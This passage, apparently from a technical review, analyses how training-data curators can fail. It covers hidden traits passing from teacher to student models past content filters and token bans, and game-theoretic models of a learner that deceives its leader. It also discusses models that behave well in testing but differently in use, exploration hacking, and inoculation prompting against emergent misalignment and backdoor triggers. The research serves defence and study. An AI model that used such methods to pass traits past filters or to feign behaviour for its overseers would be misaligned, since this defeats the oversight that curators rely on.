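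The two-weight model illustrates this. Suppose that teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and that one step on the input (1, 0) with target 1 takes the teacher to (0.1, 0). The curator forbids the input (1, 0), so the teacher labels (1, 3) instead, with the output 0.1. A student that fits this example ends at (0.01, 0.03). Its output on the forbidden input has risen from 0 to 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's. If the teacher had labeled (0, 1) instead, its output would have been 0 and the student would have learned nothing. The shared start also matters. A student that starts at (0, 0.1) has to lower its output on (1, 3) to match the teacher's, so it ends at (−0.02, 0.04), and its first weight moves away from the teacher's.

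The theorem covers any choice of inputs, but not a filter that also selects among the teacher's answers. It is also local, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. The theorem also does not give the size of the effect.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned the digits through its ordinary outputs. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Its training steps pointed towards learning digits 78% of the time, though only very slightly (the average cosine was below 0.01).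 When the researchers removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

### Text that contradicts the trait

Ordinary prose with a fixed meaning might leave less room for a hidden trait than numbers, which mean little to a reader. Gisler and colleagues tested this by having a teacher paraphrase sentences they supplied. The teacher and the student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal when the sentences were about something else.

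In the harder condition, the sentences attacked the teacher's favourite animal. One of them called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students chose the animal than students that trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences:

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |

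A curator who read these datasets would have expected the hostile one to make dolphins less popular. Softened criticism is unlikely to explain the result, because in a further check only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones had softened or reversed the sentiment.

However, the hostile text itself may do little to change a preference, since students trained on a neutral teacher's hostile paraphrases showed about the same preference for the animals as the original model. The effect also varied by animal. With unrelated sentences, it was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the 3.6 points for owls could have been due to chance.

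The trait survives because the biased teacher chooses the wording. However, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers in the lists destroys the signal. Having a trusted model rewrite suspect text might therefore work better than deleting suspicious examples, but this is only a guess from these results.

### Banning one sign after another

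A curator might instead forbid the words or symbols that carry the trait. Madl tried this with a public list of offensive terms, excluding 55 tokens from the student's loss so that it never trained on them. Five of those tokens that the teachers favoured still became 1,000 to 100,000 times more likely. A model calculates the scores of all tokens from the same internal state, so training that raises the scores of closely related words also raises the score of the forbidden word.

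In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when the list of bans keeps growing. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, instructions that set one of 16 traits, such as a love of snails or an emotion. The models then continued lists in six formats without words, including numbers, punctuation and DNA-like strings. There were 192 combinations of model, trait and format.

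For each combination, Kim and Choi looked for the character that the teacher overused most in a particular position, compared with a neutral model. They banned it there, generated new lists and looked again. A teacher that loved slugs first overused 8 as the second digit, then 3 as the third, then 8 as the third. After that, no excess was large enough to count. An initial excess appeared in 131 of the 192 combinations, and banning it produced a new one in 102 of those. None of the 24 runs that compared neutral instructions produced one.

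The count of 102 needs some care, because most of the early replacements were tendencies that many traits shared and that existed before the ban. Banning the largest excess left the next largest at the top. Stronger evidence comes from a test that imposed the same bans on all eight animal traits. The remaining text still usually identified the animal. In 45 of 48 cases, the pattern in one half of a teacher's output matched the other half better than it matched any other teacher's output, compared with 6 expected by chance.

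Meaning is part of what identifies the trait. A teacher that preferred lions raised the share of numbers from 700 upwards by 6.6 percentage points, while one that preferred mice wrote more numbers below 300. Across 28 animals, larger and faster ones tended to go with larger numbers. When Kim and Choi held the model's internal directions for size and speed at neutral values, the spread between animals halved.

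Banning digits altogether made the task impossible, and the snail teacher then wrote "Snail" over and over. With the name banned, it wrote "snai", and with the first three letters banned, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". A real filter would catch most such answers, so this test shows how a trait can still appear when outputs are banned, but it is weak evidence of what would get past a filter in practice.

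### What the student still learned

To see how much of the trait reached a student, Kim and Choi trained one student on numbers from a raven lover and another on numbers from a snail lover. Transfer is the difference between the two students in how strongly they prefer the name "raven" to "snail". The researchers then changed the teachers' data in various ways:

| Change | Reduction in transfer |
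|---|---|
| Make the average first digit equal for both teachers | None detected |
| Ban 4 overused features | 36% |
| Ban 14 overused features | 74% |
| Patch the circuit's relay parts | 46% |
| Patch the relay and identity parts | 52% |
| Patch random parts | None detected |

Patching means replacing the output of selected parts of the teacher with what those parts produce under a neutral instruction. The relay parts carry the trait into the text, and the identity parts carry information about which trait it is. The reductions from these patches are relative to patching random parts.

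Visible differences between the datasets were a poor guide to what the student learned. Equalizing the first digits removed the most readable difference but had no detectable effect on transfer. Banning 14 features cut transfer to about a quarter, although the character frequencies in the two datasets still differed 81% as much as before. A curator relying on a filter's score could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the filter reduced transfer.

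Kim and Choi conclude that bans on surface features cannot stop this kind of trait and that a defence can target the circuit instead. But in their experiments, the wider ban reduced transfer more than either patch did. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the combined patch runs from 18% to 87%), and all the student results come from one pair of animals, one format and one model. The baseline effect was also small. In the three datasets for which they report it, the odds of "raven" over "snail" differed between the two students by only about 2% to 4%.

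Bans worked better on teachers that had acquired their trait through fine-tuning instead of an instruction. In 144 combinations, these teachers never overused a character beyond the threshold. Fine-tuning had mainly taught them to favour the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for chub. When digits were banned, they wrote the name, and when the name was banned, they wrote other words with the same beginning. Once the fragment was banned too, Kim and Choi could find no further trace of the trait. A curator who sees only the finished lists cannot tell which kind of teacher wrote them.

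### Does it need a shared starting model?

Most of these experiments use a teacher and a student that began as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why that matters. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, and a student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait. The direction represents owls inside the model, but its side effects on numbers are specific to that model, so a different model cannot learn the same shift from them.

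*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and others that used a more open-ended task than continuing number lists. Even after filters had removed specific mentions of a bias, the remaining text transferred it between model families such as Gemma and GPT. None of the filters the researchers tried reliably removed the bias, even when the defender knew what it was. Using a teacher from a different family therefore looks like reasonable protection for lists of numbers but not for prose.

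### Is it an artifact of the training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw no increase in preference with full fine-tuning or with plain gradient descent.

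Kim and Choi, however, trained all their students' parameters with plain gradient descent and still measured transfer. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they used a more sensitive measure. A 2% to 4% change in odds would hardly show in a count of favourite animals. Full fine-tuning may therefore make the effect harmlessly small in these experiments without removing it. That is compatible with a theorem that fixes the direction of a step but not its size.

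Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, where Blank and colleagues did find it. The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One of Nief and colleagues' Qwen students named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% without a system prompt.

This fragility is only partly reassuring. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had not transferred it to a student, and changing how the student trained could then make the trait transfer. The information was already in the data, and the training method determined whether the student learned it. A curator who publishes a dataset does not control how others train on it.

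### Related traits and later generations

Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 traits in a category, such as colours, and measured how much a student's probability for each of the 30 increased. In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability for green more than for emerald. The gains tended to go to similar traits, so a curator should test for a suspected trait and others like it.

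A student model can also teach another student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model to favor owls and trained a chain of ten students from each. Every student started as a fresh copy of the original model and was trained on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, their students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

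The trait therefore decayed, but slowly after the first step. These figures may be higher than a typical chain would give, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for how many of their answers passed the filter. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed. The trait died out in a separate chain whose teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers. A strict filter can protect a student by leaving it little data to learn from.

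Animal preferences are also much simpler than the traits that worry safety researchers. Apart from Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teachers, the closest case is Madl's experiment on sycophancy, which he defined as agreeing with users' false claims. Students acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from the loss. But the prompts still contained factual claims for the model to agree with, so the data were still related to the trait.

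### What a filter can certify

A content filter can ensure that a dataset contains no example it detects as bad, but not that a model trained on the dataset lacks the trait. The filter is still useful because a student readily learns a trait from examples that openly display it. In terms of the earlier proxy bound, the filter's score has no known ε, and examining each example more carefully does not provide one when the signal is spread across thousands of examples.

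Audits of the whole dataset can do more. Hu and colleagues use the model that wrote the data to search for the instruction that best predicts it. On number lists, this search named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The seven other kinds of search that did not use the model's own description never succeeded. Jürß and Liò compare the average wording of a suspect dataset with answers from clean models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of a bias when they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, and 0.46 when they did not know which model wrote it. Each of their datasets was entirely biased towards a single topic, and the method cannot tell praise from criticism.

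That difference is a measured benefit of provenance, a record of where data came from. For text written by a model, a useful record would include the model, its starting point, its earlier fine-tuning and its instructions. A curator with this record can ask the teacher directly about a trait that isn't visible in its number lists, avoid a teacher that shares the student's starting point, and find the teacher's other data if a problem appears later. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the teacher, and Madl reaches a similar conclusion for behaviours like sycophancy, but neither study tests how well this works.

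Testing the teacher is still a proxy, and it can miss a trait that appears only on a cue. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls without a system prompt. But their internal activations were still shifted towards the first teachers', and adding a student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can pass it on, so for now a curator has reason to also record which models taught the teacher.

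## What if the learner or a second curator has aims of its own?

A model can exploit a flawed objective accidentally or strategically. The exploitation is accidental when training reaches a model that scores well on P and badly on F, although nothing in the process aimed at that gap. For example, the two-weight model (0, 1) passes a test on (1, 1) only because it lies on the line of perfect fits. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that even reward hacking need not be intentional. The exploitation is strategic when the follower chooses its response to change what the leader does next, as when a student fails a placement test on purpose to get into an easier class.

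To tell accidental exploitation from strategic behavior, suppose the curator promises to ignore the result of a training run. If the exploitation was accidental, the run produces the same model as before, because the model depends only on the data, the starting point and the algorithm. A strategic follower may respond differently because it no longer has a reason to pretend.

### The objection to game language

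Calling data curation a game seems misleading, because a loss minimizer has no interests. Gradient descent cannot bluff or bargain, and nobody can deter it. A curator who thinks of training as an opponent may look for motives when the problem is a missing example, and so choose the wrong remedy.

The usual reply is that the curator's problem has the same form whether or not the follower has aims of its own, because a follower needs only a rule φ. The best x is the same whether φ describes a calculation or a decision.

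The reply works as long as φ stays the same while the curator studies it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) describes the case where it changes. If the follower always gives the best immediate response, the leader faces something like an ordinary control problem, in which it experiments, measures the results and improves an estimate. But a follower who looks ahead can distort the measurements.

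In their game, the leader sets an incentive in each of T rounds and tries to estimate a number that only the follower knows. The follower also knows how the leader learns. Departing from the best immediate response leaves the follower worse off in that round, but it moves the leader's estimate towards a value the follower prefers. Güçlü and colleagues cap the expected total of the squared departures at C and ask how much the leader loses in total compared with a leader who knows the number from the start.

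In the worst case, up to constant factors, the best learning method loses the larger of log T and C, as long as C is no larger than T. With no manipulation, the total grows so slowly that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the average never shrinks, however long the leader watches. More pilot runs would therefore help a curator to learn a fixed φ but might not help against a strategic follower. (A little manipulation can even help the leader. In one of their examples the leader's estimates were biased, and the follower's interference partly cancelled the bias.)

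### A poacher who pretends

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who infers the follower's payoffs from the follower's responses. Unlike the student in machine teaching, who is unaware of the lesson plan, this follower knows about the leader's plan and can act as if it had different payoffs.

In their main example, rangers protect two conservation areas but can patrol only one at a time. A poacher sees how they divide their time and picks an area. Black-market prices vary, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the poacher knows which:

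| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Rangers' payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | ⅓ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the rangers do best by spending three-quarters of their time in area 1. The poacher's expected payoff is then 0 in either area, and if the poacher breaks the tie in the rangers' favour by attacking area 1, the rangers expect ½. Against type B, the rangers do best by splitting their time equally, and they expect 0. If poachers respond honestly, the rangers can tell the types apart with a trial patrol that spends 60% of the time in area 1, because type A then prefers area 1 and type B prefers area 2. The rangers then average ¼.

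But a type A poacher has a reason to hide its type. If it attacks area 2 during the trial, as type B would, the rangers divide their time equally. The poacher then attacks area 1, again as type B would, and expects a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The rangers' average payoff is 0.

The rangers can recover almost all of the loss by committing in advance to a policy that fixes a patrol for each type they might observe. If the poacher acts like type A, the rangers spend three-quarters of their time in area 1. If the poacher acts like type B, they spend slightly more than half their time there. The time beyond half makes a real type B prefer area 2, which lowers the rangers' payoff by about 0.005. A type A poacher who wants to keep passing for type B then has to attack area 2 as well, where type A's expected payoff is −⅓, less than it would get by acting honestly.

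| Situation | Rangers' payoff against A | Against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types are honest | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| A imitates B, and the rangers have no policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rangers commit to the policy | ½ | −0.005 | 0.2475 |
| Same policy, but A stops pretending once the patrol is set | 0 | −0.005 | −0.0025 |

The best single patrol for both types also yields 0, so the gain comes from making the patrol depend on what the rangers observe. It also comes from accepting a worse response from type B, although an optimistic leader would break that tie the other way.

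As the last row of the table shows, the policy works only if a poacher who imitates type B keeps doing so to the end. If type A can act like type B during the trial and then attack area 1, the policy does slightly worse than nothing. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work, though they expect that a policy designed for it would do at least as well as the best single patrol. This may be the most relevant case for a curator, since a model that behaves well in testing may behave differently in use.

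### The limits of deception

The poacher could imitate only one other type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate a type with any payoffs. It proves that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds.

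Suppose the follower wants the leader to make a particular move. The follower acts as if it would answer any other move with the response that hurts the leader most. The leader then expects no more than the maximin value from any other move, so it has no reason to refuse the follower's preferred move if that offers at least as much. If the preferred move offers less, the threat fails, because the leader can secure the maximin value without knowing anything about the follower. The harder part of the proof shows that some consistent set of payoffs always produces the behaviour the follower needs, so the leader cannot detect the deception by looking for contradictions in that behaviour.

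In the poacher example, the rangers' maximin value is about −0.0025. Type A could get at most about 1.005, no matter which payoffs it imitated, so pretending to be type B was already close to the best possible lie.

Deception can eliminate the whole advantage of moving first. In one of Birmpas and colleagues' examples, an honest follower gets 0.1 and the leader 0.9, while a deceptive follower can get 1 and leave the leader with 0. The follower's result in that example depends on how the leader breaks ties, because the leader ends up indifferent between several moves and only one of them gives the follower 1. For most payoff tables, the follower can remove the tie by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its payoff.

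A follower can do this without knowing the leader's payoffs at the start. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that it can learn the best deception efficiently by trying out different false payoffs. Their leader treats each attempt as a new opponent, as an online platform might if one customer opened many accounts. A leader that doesn't try to model the follower can also be misled. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that sees only the rewards from its own moves and learns by trial and error. If the follower sticks to a misleading set of responses, the leader eventually settles on the best move against those responses. A curator who watches only P is in much the same position as this leader.

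These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In Gan and colleagues' randomly generated games, a leader who simply trusted a deceptive follower usually did almost as well as one facing an honest follower, although the loss grew with the number of possible follower types. Deception can also help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to prefer mutual cooperation makes the leader confident enough to cooperate, and both end up better off.

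Finding the best policy is also hard when there are many types. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come reasonably close to the best policy in every game. The problem becomes manageable if the number of types is fixed, or if the leader may randomize between outcomes and uses only policies under which honesty is always the follower's best choice. Patience is another defence. Chen and colleagues describe work by Haghtalab and others in which a leader who cares about the distant future can induce honest responses from a less patient follower.

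### Does this apply to language models?

In experiments such as those of Jang and colleagues, language models have acted strategically under training, in some cases because the researchers had first trained them to. The model is then the strategic player, and its answers affect what happens next. The objection to game language still applies to the training algorithm.

The theorems on deception do not transfer directly to language models, because they assume a follower with fixed payoffs who optimizes well, and nobody can write down a payoff table for a language model. But they give reason to question an assumption behind most data selection, that a model's behaviour in a pilot run is evidence about φ regardless of how the curator plans to use the results.

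If a curator can't trust anything the model does in testing, every dataset has the same worst case, which is the worst model that training could produce. Not deploying the model is the only option whose result doesn't depend on how the model responds, so in practice it sets the curator's maximin value, the best outcome the curator can guarantee.

### Two curators and one model

A second curator is easier to credit with aims, because it consists of people. Developers choose what their models learn from, and users choose which outputs to share. Some of the shared outputs end up in later training data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model this loop with an owner and a public, each with a fixed score for every possible output:

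1. The owner draws a pool of the model's outputs and picks from it, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the owner's score.
2. The owner trains the next model on the picks. The analysis assumes that this model reproduces their distribution exactly.
3. The public picks from the new model's outputs in the same way, using its own scores.
4. The public's picks join the dataset, and the cycle starts again.

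Over time the original data shrink to a negligible share. With a large pool, each time a curator picks, the odds of one output over another are multiplied by e raised to the difference in their scores. Suppose two outputs are equally common at first and both curators score one of them a point higher. If both sets of picks carry over in full, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, every round. The other output's share falls from 50% to 12% after one round and to 0.25% after three.

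Falahati and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing each side's favourites, meaning the outputs with its highest score:

| Overlap between favourites | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| Complete | The shared favourites, in their original proportions |
| Partial | Only the outputs that are favourites of both sides |
| None | Those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best |

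In each case, the share of everything else shrinks exponentially. Complete agreement therefore does not protect diversity, because if the two sides share a single favourite, the model ends up producing only that output. When their favourites only partly overlap, an output that the public loves but the owner only likes also disappears. The limit also depends on which outputs the first model produced, much as a warm-started model depends on data that the curator has since replaced.

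A safety curator might welcome this narrowing if the favourites were reliably safe, but the loop selects on scores, and repetition magnifies any errors in them. If both sides overrate a harmful output by half a point, the error multiplies its odds by e in one round, which may hardly matter, but by about 22,000 over ten rounds. Many rounds of mild selection on a proxy can do as much damage as one extremely strict selection.

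### Who wins when the curators disagree?

The result for disjoint favourites, in which the owner sets the limits and the public chooses within them, is less secure than the other two. It depends on how strongly the public's picks shape the next model. Suppose there are three outputs:

| Output | Owner's score | Public's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 2 |

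According to the theorem, X wins because it is the owner's only favourite. But if both sets of picks carry over in full, each option's scores are added in the exponent, and the option with the highest sum wins. Here that is the compromise, Y, which would make up about 99% of the model's outputs after five rounds if all options started with equal shares.

The experiments don't settle the question. Falahati and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the preferences of an owner who wanted short responses and a public that wanted five or six words. The responses ended up around four words long. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could be a compromise that neither side preferred or a win for the owner.

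This also affects whether the curators report their preferences honestly. Falahati and colleagues prove that neither side can gain by misstating its preferences, which makes sense if the owner's favourites always set the limits. If the scores are added together, though, a curator can gain by exaggerating. An owner who reported four times the true scores would give X a total of 8 and Y a total of 7.5, so X would win after all. The public would have the same incentive to exaggerate, and each curator would then have to judge how well the other's choices reflect its true preferences.

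They also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, this kind of curation cannot simultaneously preserve the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the first model.

### Taking turns instead of filtering twice

Filtering in sequence is harsh because an output has to do well with both curators. In a follow-up, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati and colleagues instead choose one of two preferences at random for each selection. An output that only one side likes then still becomes more common whenever that side's preference is used. If the two sides' favourite outputs are far enough apart, the model keeps producing both, in proportions close to the probabilities of choosing each preference. Under stricter conditions, the result matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a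 standard definition of a fair compromise.

In practice, a minority preference can still disappear. The researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures, selecting for two of ten classes, and used entropy to measure how evenly the pictures were spread over the classes. Entropy was 1.10 when each preference applied half the time and 0.79 with a 40–60 split. With a 30–70 split it was 0.04, about the same as with a single preference. A generator that devoted 30% of its pictures to one class and 70% to another would have scored 0.61. A safety curator doesn't always want both preferences to survive, because taking turns also preserves harmful outputs if one side likes them.

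Real data can stabilize a model that trains on its own curated outputs. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) covers the case of many curators with noisy and differing tastes. A model trained only on its own curated outputs still converges, but a tiny change in the scores can completely change the result. For instance, two outputs that tie for the top score both survive, but if one scores even slightly higher, the other eventually disappears. Mixing in data from a fixed reference source removes this sensitivity. The proof requires the reference data to make up more than 1 − 1/K of the total when curators choose from pools of K candidates. That is a large share, over half for pairs and over 90% for pools of ten, although smaller shares may work in practice.

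Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human curation of one model can make it fit its users' preferences less well. The extra curation changes the other model, whose outputs then return to the first as training data. Earlier theory found that more curation always improves a model's long-run fit with human preferences, but only for a model that trains solely on its own outputs.

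Preferences may also change along with the model, as they do in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). If the first model and its users both lean strongly enough towards one output, the bias reinforces itself until only that output is left. A curator who used the users' later choices as P would record a steady improvement while this happened.

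## How can a curator guard against a bad response?

The simplest defence is for the curator to choose data that would still produce a tolerable model if the learner's response differed slightly from the expected one. This requires no change to the training procedure.

### Leaving a margin

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, give this idea an exact form. They fix a margin δ and let the follower make any response whose payoff is less than δ below the best one available. The leader then picks the move with the best worst case over those responses. The curator's version is:

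choose x to minimize [ the highest F(θ) among models whose training loss is less than δ above the minimum ].

The same margin allows for the shortfall whatever its cause, whether training stops early or the curator is slightly wrong about the loss that the learner minimizes.

In the earlier game with moves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, an optimistic leader plays *a* half the time and counts on 2.5, while a pessimistic leader has no best choice. Suppose δ is 0.02. If the leader plays *a* 49% of the time, *c* is worth exactly 0.02 less to the follower than *d*, so *c* falls outside the margin. The robust leader therefore makes this choice and gets 2.49. If the definition included responses exactly δ worse, the leader would have to play *a* less than 49% of the time and could always gain by moving slightly closer to 49%, so no choice would be best. The definition excludes those responses, and Gan and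 colleagues prove that with this definition every finite game has a robust equilibrium for every positive δ.

The robust payoff lies between the maximin value and the optimistic payoff, and it never falls as δ shrinks. Whether it approaches the optimistic payoff as δ goes to zero depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for every follower response, the leader has a strategy that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. If Δ is positive, the limit is the optimistic payoff. If payoffs also run from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the robust payoff is at most δ/Δ below the optimistic payoff.

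The proof starts from the optimistic strategy and moves a share δ/Δ of the probability to a strategy under which the desired response is best by a margin of Δ. The desired response then leads every other response by at least δ, and the leader has changed only a small part of its strategy. Requiring a larger margin can reduce the leader's guarantee much more. In the game above, where Δ is 1, *c* becomes a possible response to every mix once δ exceeds 1, and the guarantee immediately drops from 2 to 1.

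The proof needs the gap only for the response that the leader wants, so a curator would need only one dataset on which good behaviour fits clearly better than bad behaviour. In the two-weight model, adding the example (1, 0) with target 1 produces such a dataset. A margin doesn't help if nothing in the pool separates good models from bad ones. The theorem also assumes a finite list of responses, but every trained model has neighbours with almost the same loss. A curator would therefore first have to group models by behaviour.

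A robust strategy is also hard to compute. A leader can find a strong equilibrium efficiently, but Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to come within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff when the follower has n responses. The running time of their exact method grows roughly as 2ⁿ, which is manageable for ten responses but not for the possible results of a training run. They also give a faster approximate method, though its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Using an easier solution concept instead can lower the payoff substantially. In one of their games, the optimistic and maximin strategies both fall short of the robust payoff by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

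### Searching for the worst model that fits

A curator who wants protection against every exact fit faces the pessimistic bilevel problem, which has three levels. The innermost level finds the lowest training loss, which defines S(x). The middle level finds the model in S(x) with the highest P. The outer level chooses the data that make this highest P as low as possible. Because the middle level maximizes P and the outer level minimizes it, the two can't be merged, although they can be under the optimistic convention.

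Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, avoid solving any level completely before moving on to the next. In the curator's notation, and without some small smoothing terms, their problem is:

min over x, max over θ, min over θ′ of P(θ) − ρ[L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)].

L is the training loss, and the penalty ρ grows during the run. The model θ′ fits the data as well as it can. The model θ moves towards the worst behaviour it can reach, but is penalised by ρ for each unit by which its training loss exceeds that of θ′. Each round updates θ, θ′ and x by one small step, using only first derivatives. SEAL's formula also compares two models, but its main model moves towards a low P instead of a high one.

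On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables at each level, this method found the leader's best choice almost exactly in about two seconds. Two older methods were still far from it after 400 seconds.

Stein and Zemkoho remove the middle level. Under suitable conditions, the maximum of a concave problem equals the minimum of a related problem, called its dual. They replace the search for the worst response with this minimization, which they can then combine with the leader's own minimization. Their version solved all six of their small test problems, while two older reformulations solved four and three. However, the standard curvature test for a strict minimum fails at every candidate solution, so they advise against algorithms that rely on second derivatives.

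Both methods assume that the training loss is convex and that the leader's objective is concave, or dome-shaped, in the follower's response. A language model's training loss isn't convex, and even the two-weight example breaks the concavity assumption, because (1 − w1)² is bowl-shaped. Cao and colleagues prove only that their method approaches a stationary point, and their proof assumes that the response set doesn't suddenly lose members there. In the two-weight example, the response set does suddenly lose members at t = 0.

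The practical tests are also far from language models. One trains spam filters on 500 emails against senders who rewrite their messages. Across four email collections, the pessimistic filters were on average 3.6 to 20.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones, depending on the training set and loss. But the ordinary filters were trained without accounting for the senders' reactions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from pessimism and how much from anticipating any reaction at all.

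The largest test uses a network with 45,445 parameters to predict hourly bicycle rentals, then picks a stock quantity for each prediction. Any quantity within a tolerance of the predicted demand is equally good, and the worst-case cost assumes the least favourable of these quantities is picked. Over five tolerances, this cost averaged 1,551 for the pessimistic method and 1,698 for a method that solves the optimistic version.

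However, one of the five tolerances was zero, which makes the best quantity unique and the two versions the same problem. The gap there was still about as wide (1,566 against 1,706), so most of the advantage probably comes from the algorithm or its settings, not from pessimism.

### When worst-case planning is too cautious

Pessimism makes most sense when the leader cannot predict how the follower will settle ties. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study a leader with several followers who may reach any of several equilibria. The equilibrium the leader prefers may be bad for all the followers, so there is little reason to expect it. Li, Zhang and Zhu consider the usual optimism reasonable when there is only one follower. They also advise a leader who can predict the response to plan for that prediction instead of the worst case.

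Training runs are often fairly predictable. Suppose 999 of 1,000 runs on dataset A produce a model with an F of 0.05 and one produces a model with an F of 1, while every run on dataset B produces a model with an F of 0.5. A pessimistic curator picks B because its worst case is better. But if the curator can recognize the bad model and train again, A is far better. Even if the curator can't, A has an average F of about 0.051, so B is preferable only if an F of 1 would be catastrophic.

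*Simultaneous Learning and Optimization via Misspecified Saddle Point Problems* (Ahmadi and Yazdandoost Hamedani, 2025) makes the same objection to robust optimization in general and proposes learning the unknown quantity while optimizing. For a curator, this would mean learning φ from pilot runs, which works as long as studying φ doesn't change it.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting instead tries to change which model training produces, without removing any data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits into ordinary conversation. When they trained it again with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example and tested it without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.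 With an instruction about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code.

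In another dataset, insecure code appeared only after a secret trigger. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" prevented most of the resulting misalignment, even though it didn't name the trigger or mark the poisoned examples.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, and that training therefore changes the model's general behavior less. The two-weight model can illustrate this if we reinterpret its inputs and output. The first input is always 1, the second is 1 when the instruction is present, and the output is the strength of an unwanted trait. The training example is still (1, 1) with target 1, but the curator now wants an output of 0 on (1, 0).

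Suppose the model already mostly obeys the instruction, with starting weights of (0, 0.8). Only 0.2 of the trait is left to learn, and training splits it equally between the weights, ending at (0.1, 0.9). Without the instruction, the trained model then shows the trait at a strength of 0.1, compared with 1 if the curator had left the instruction out of training.

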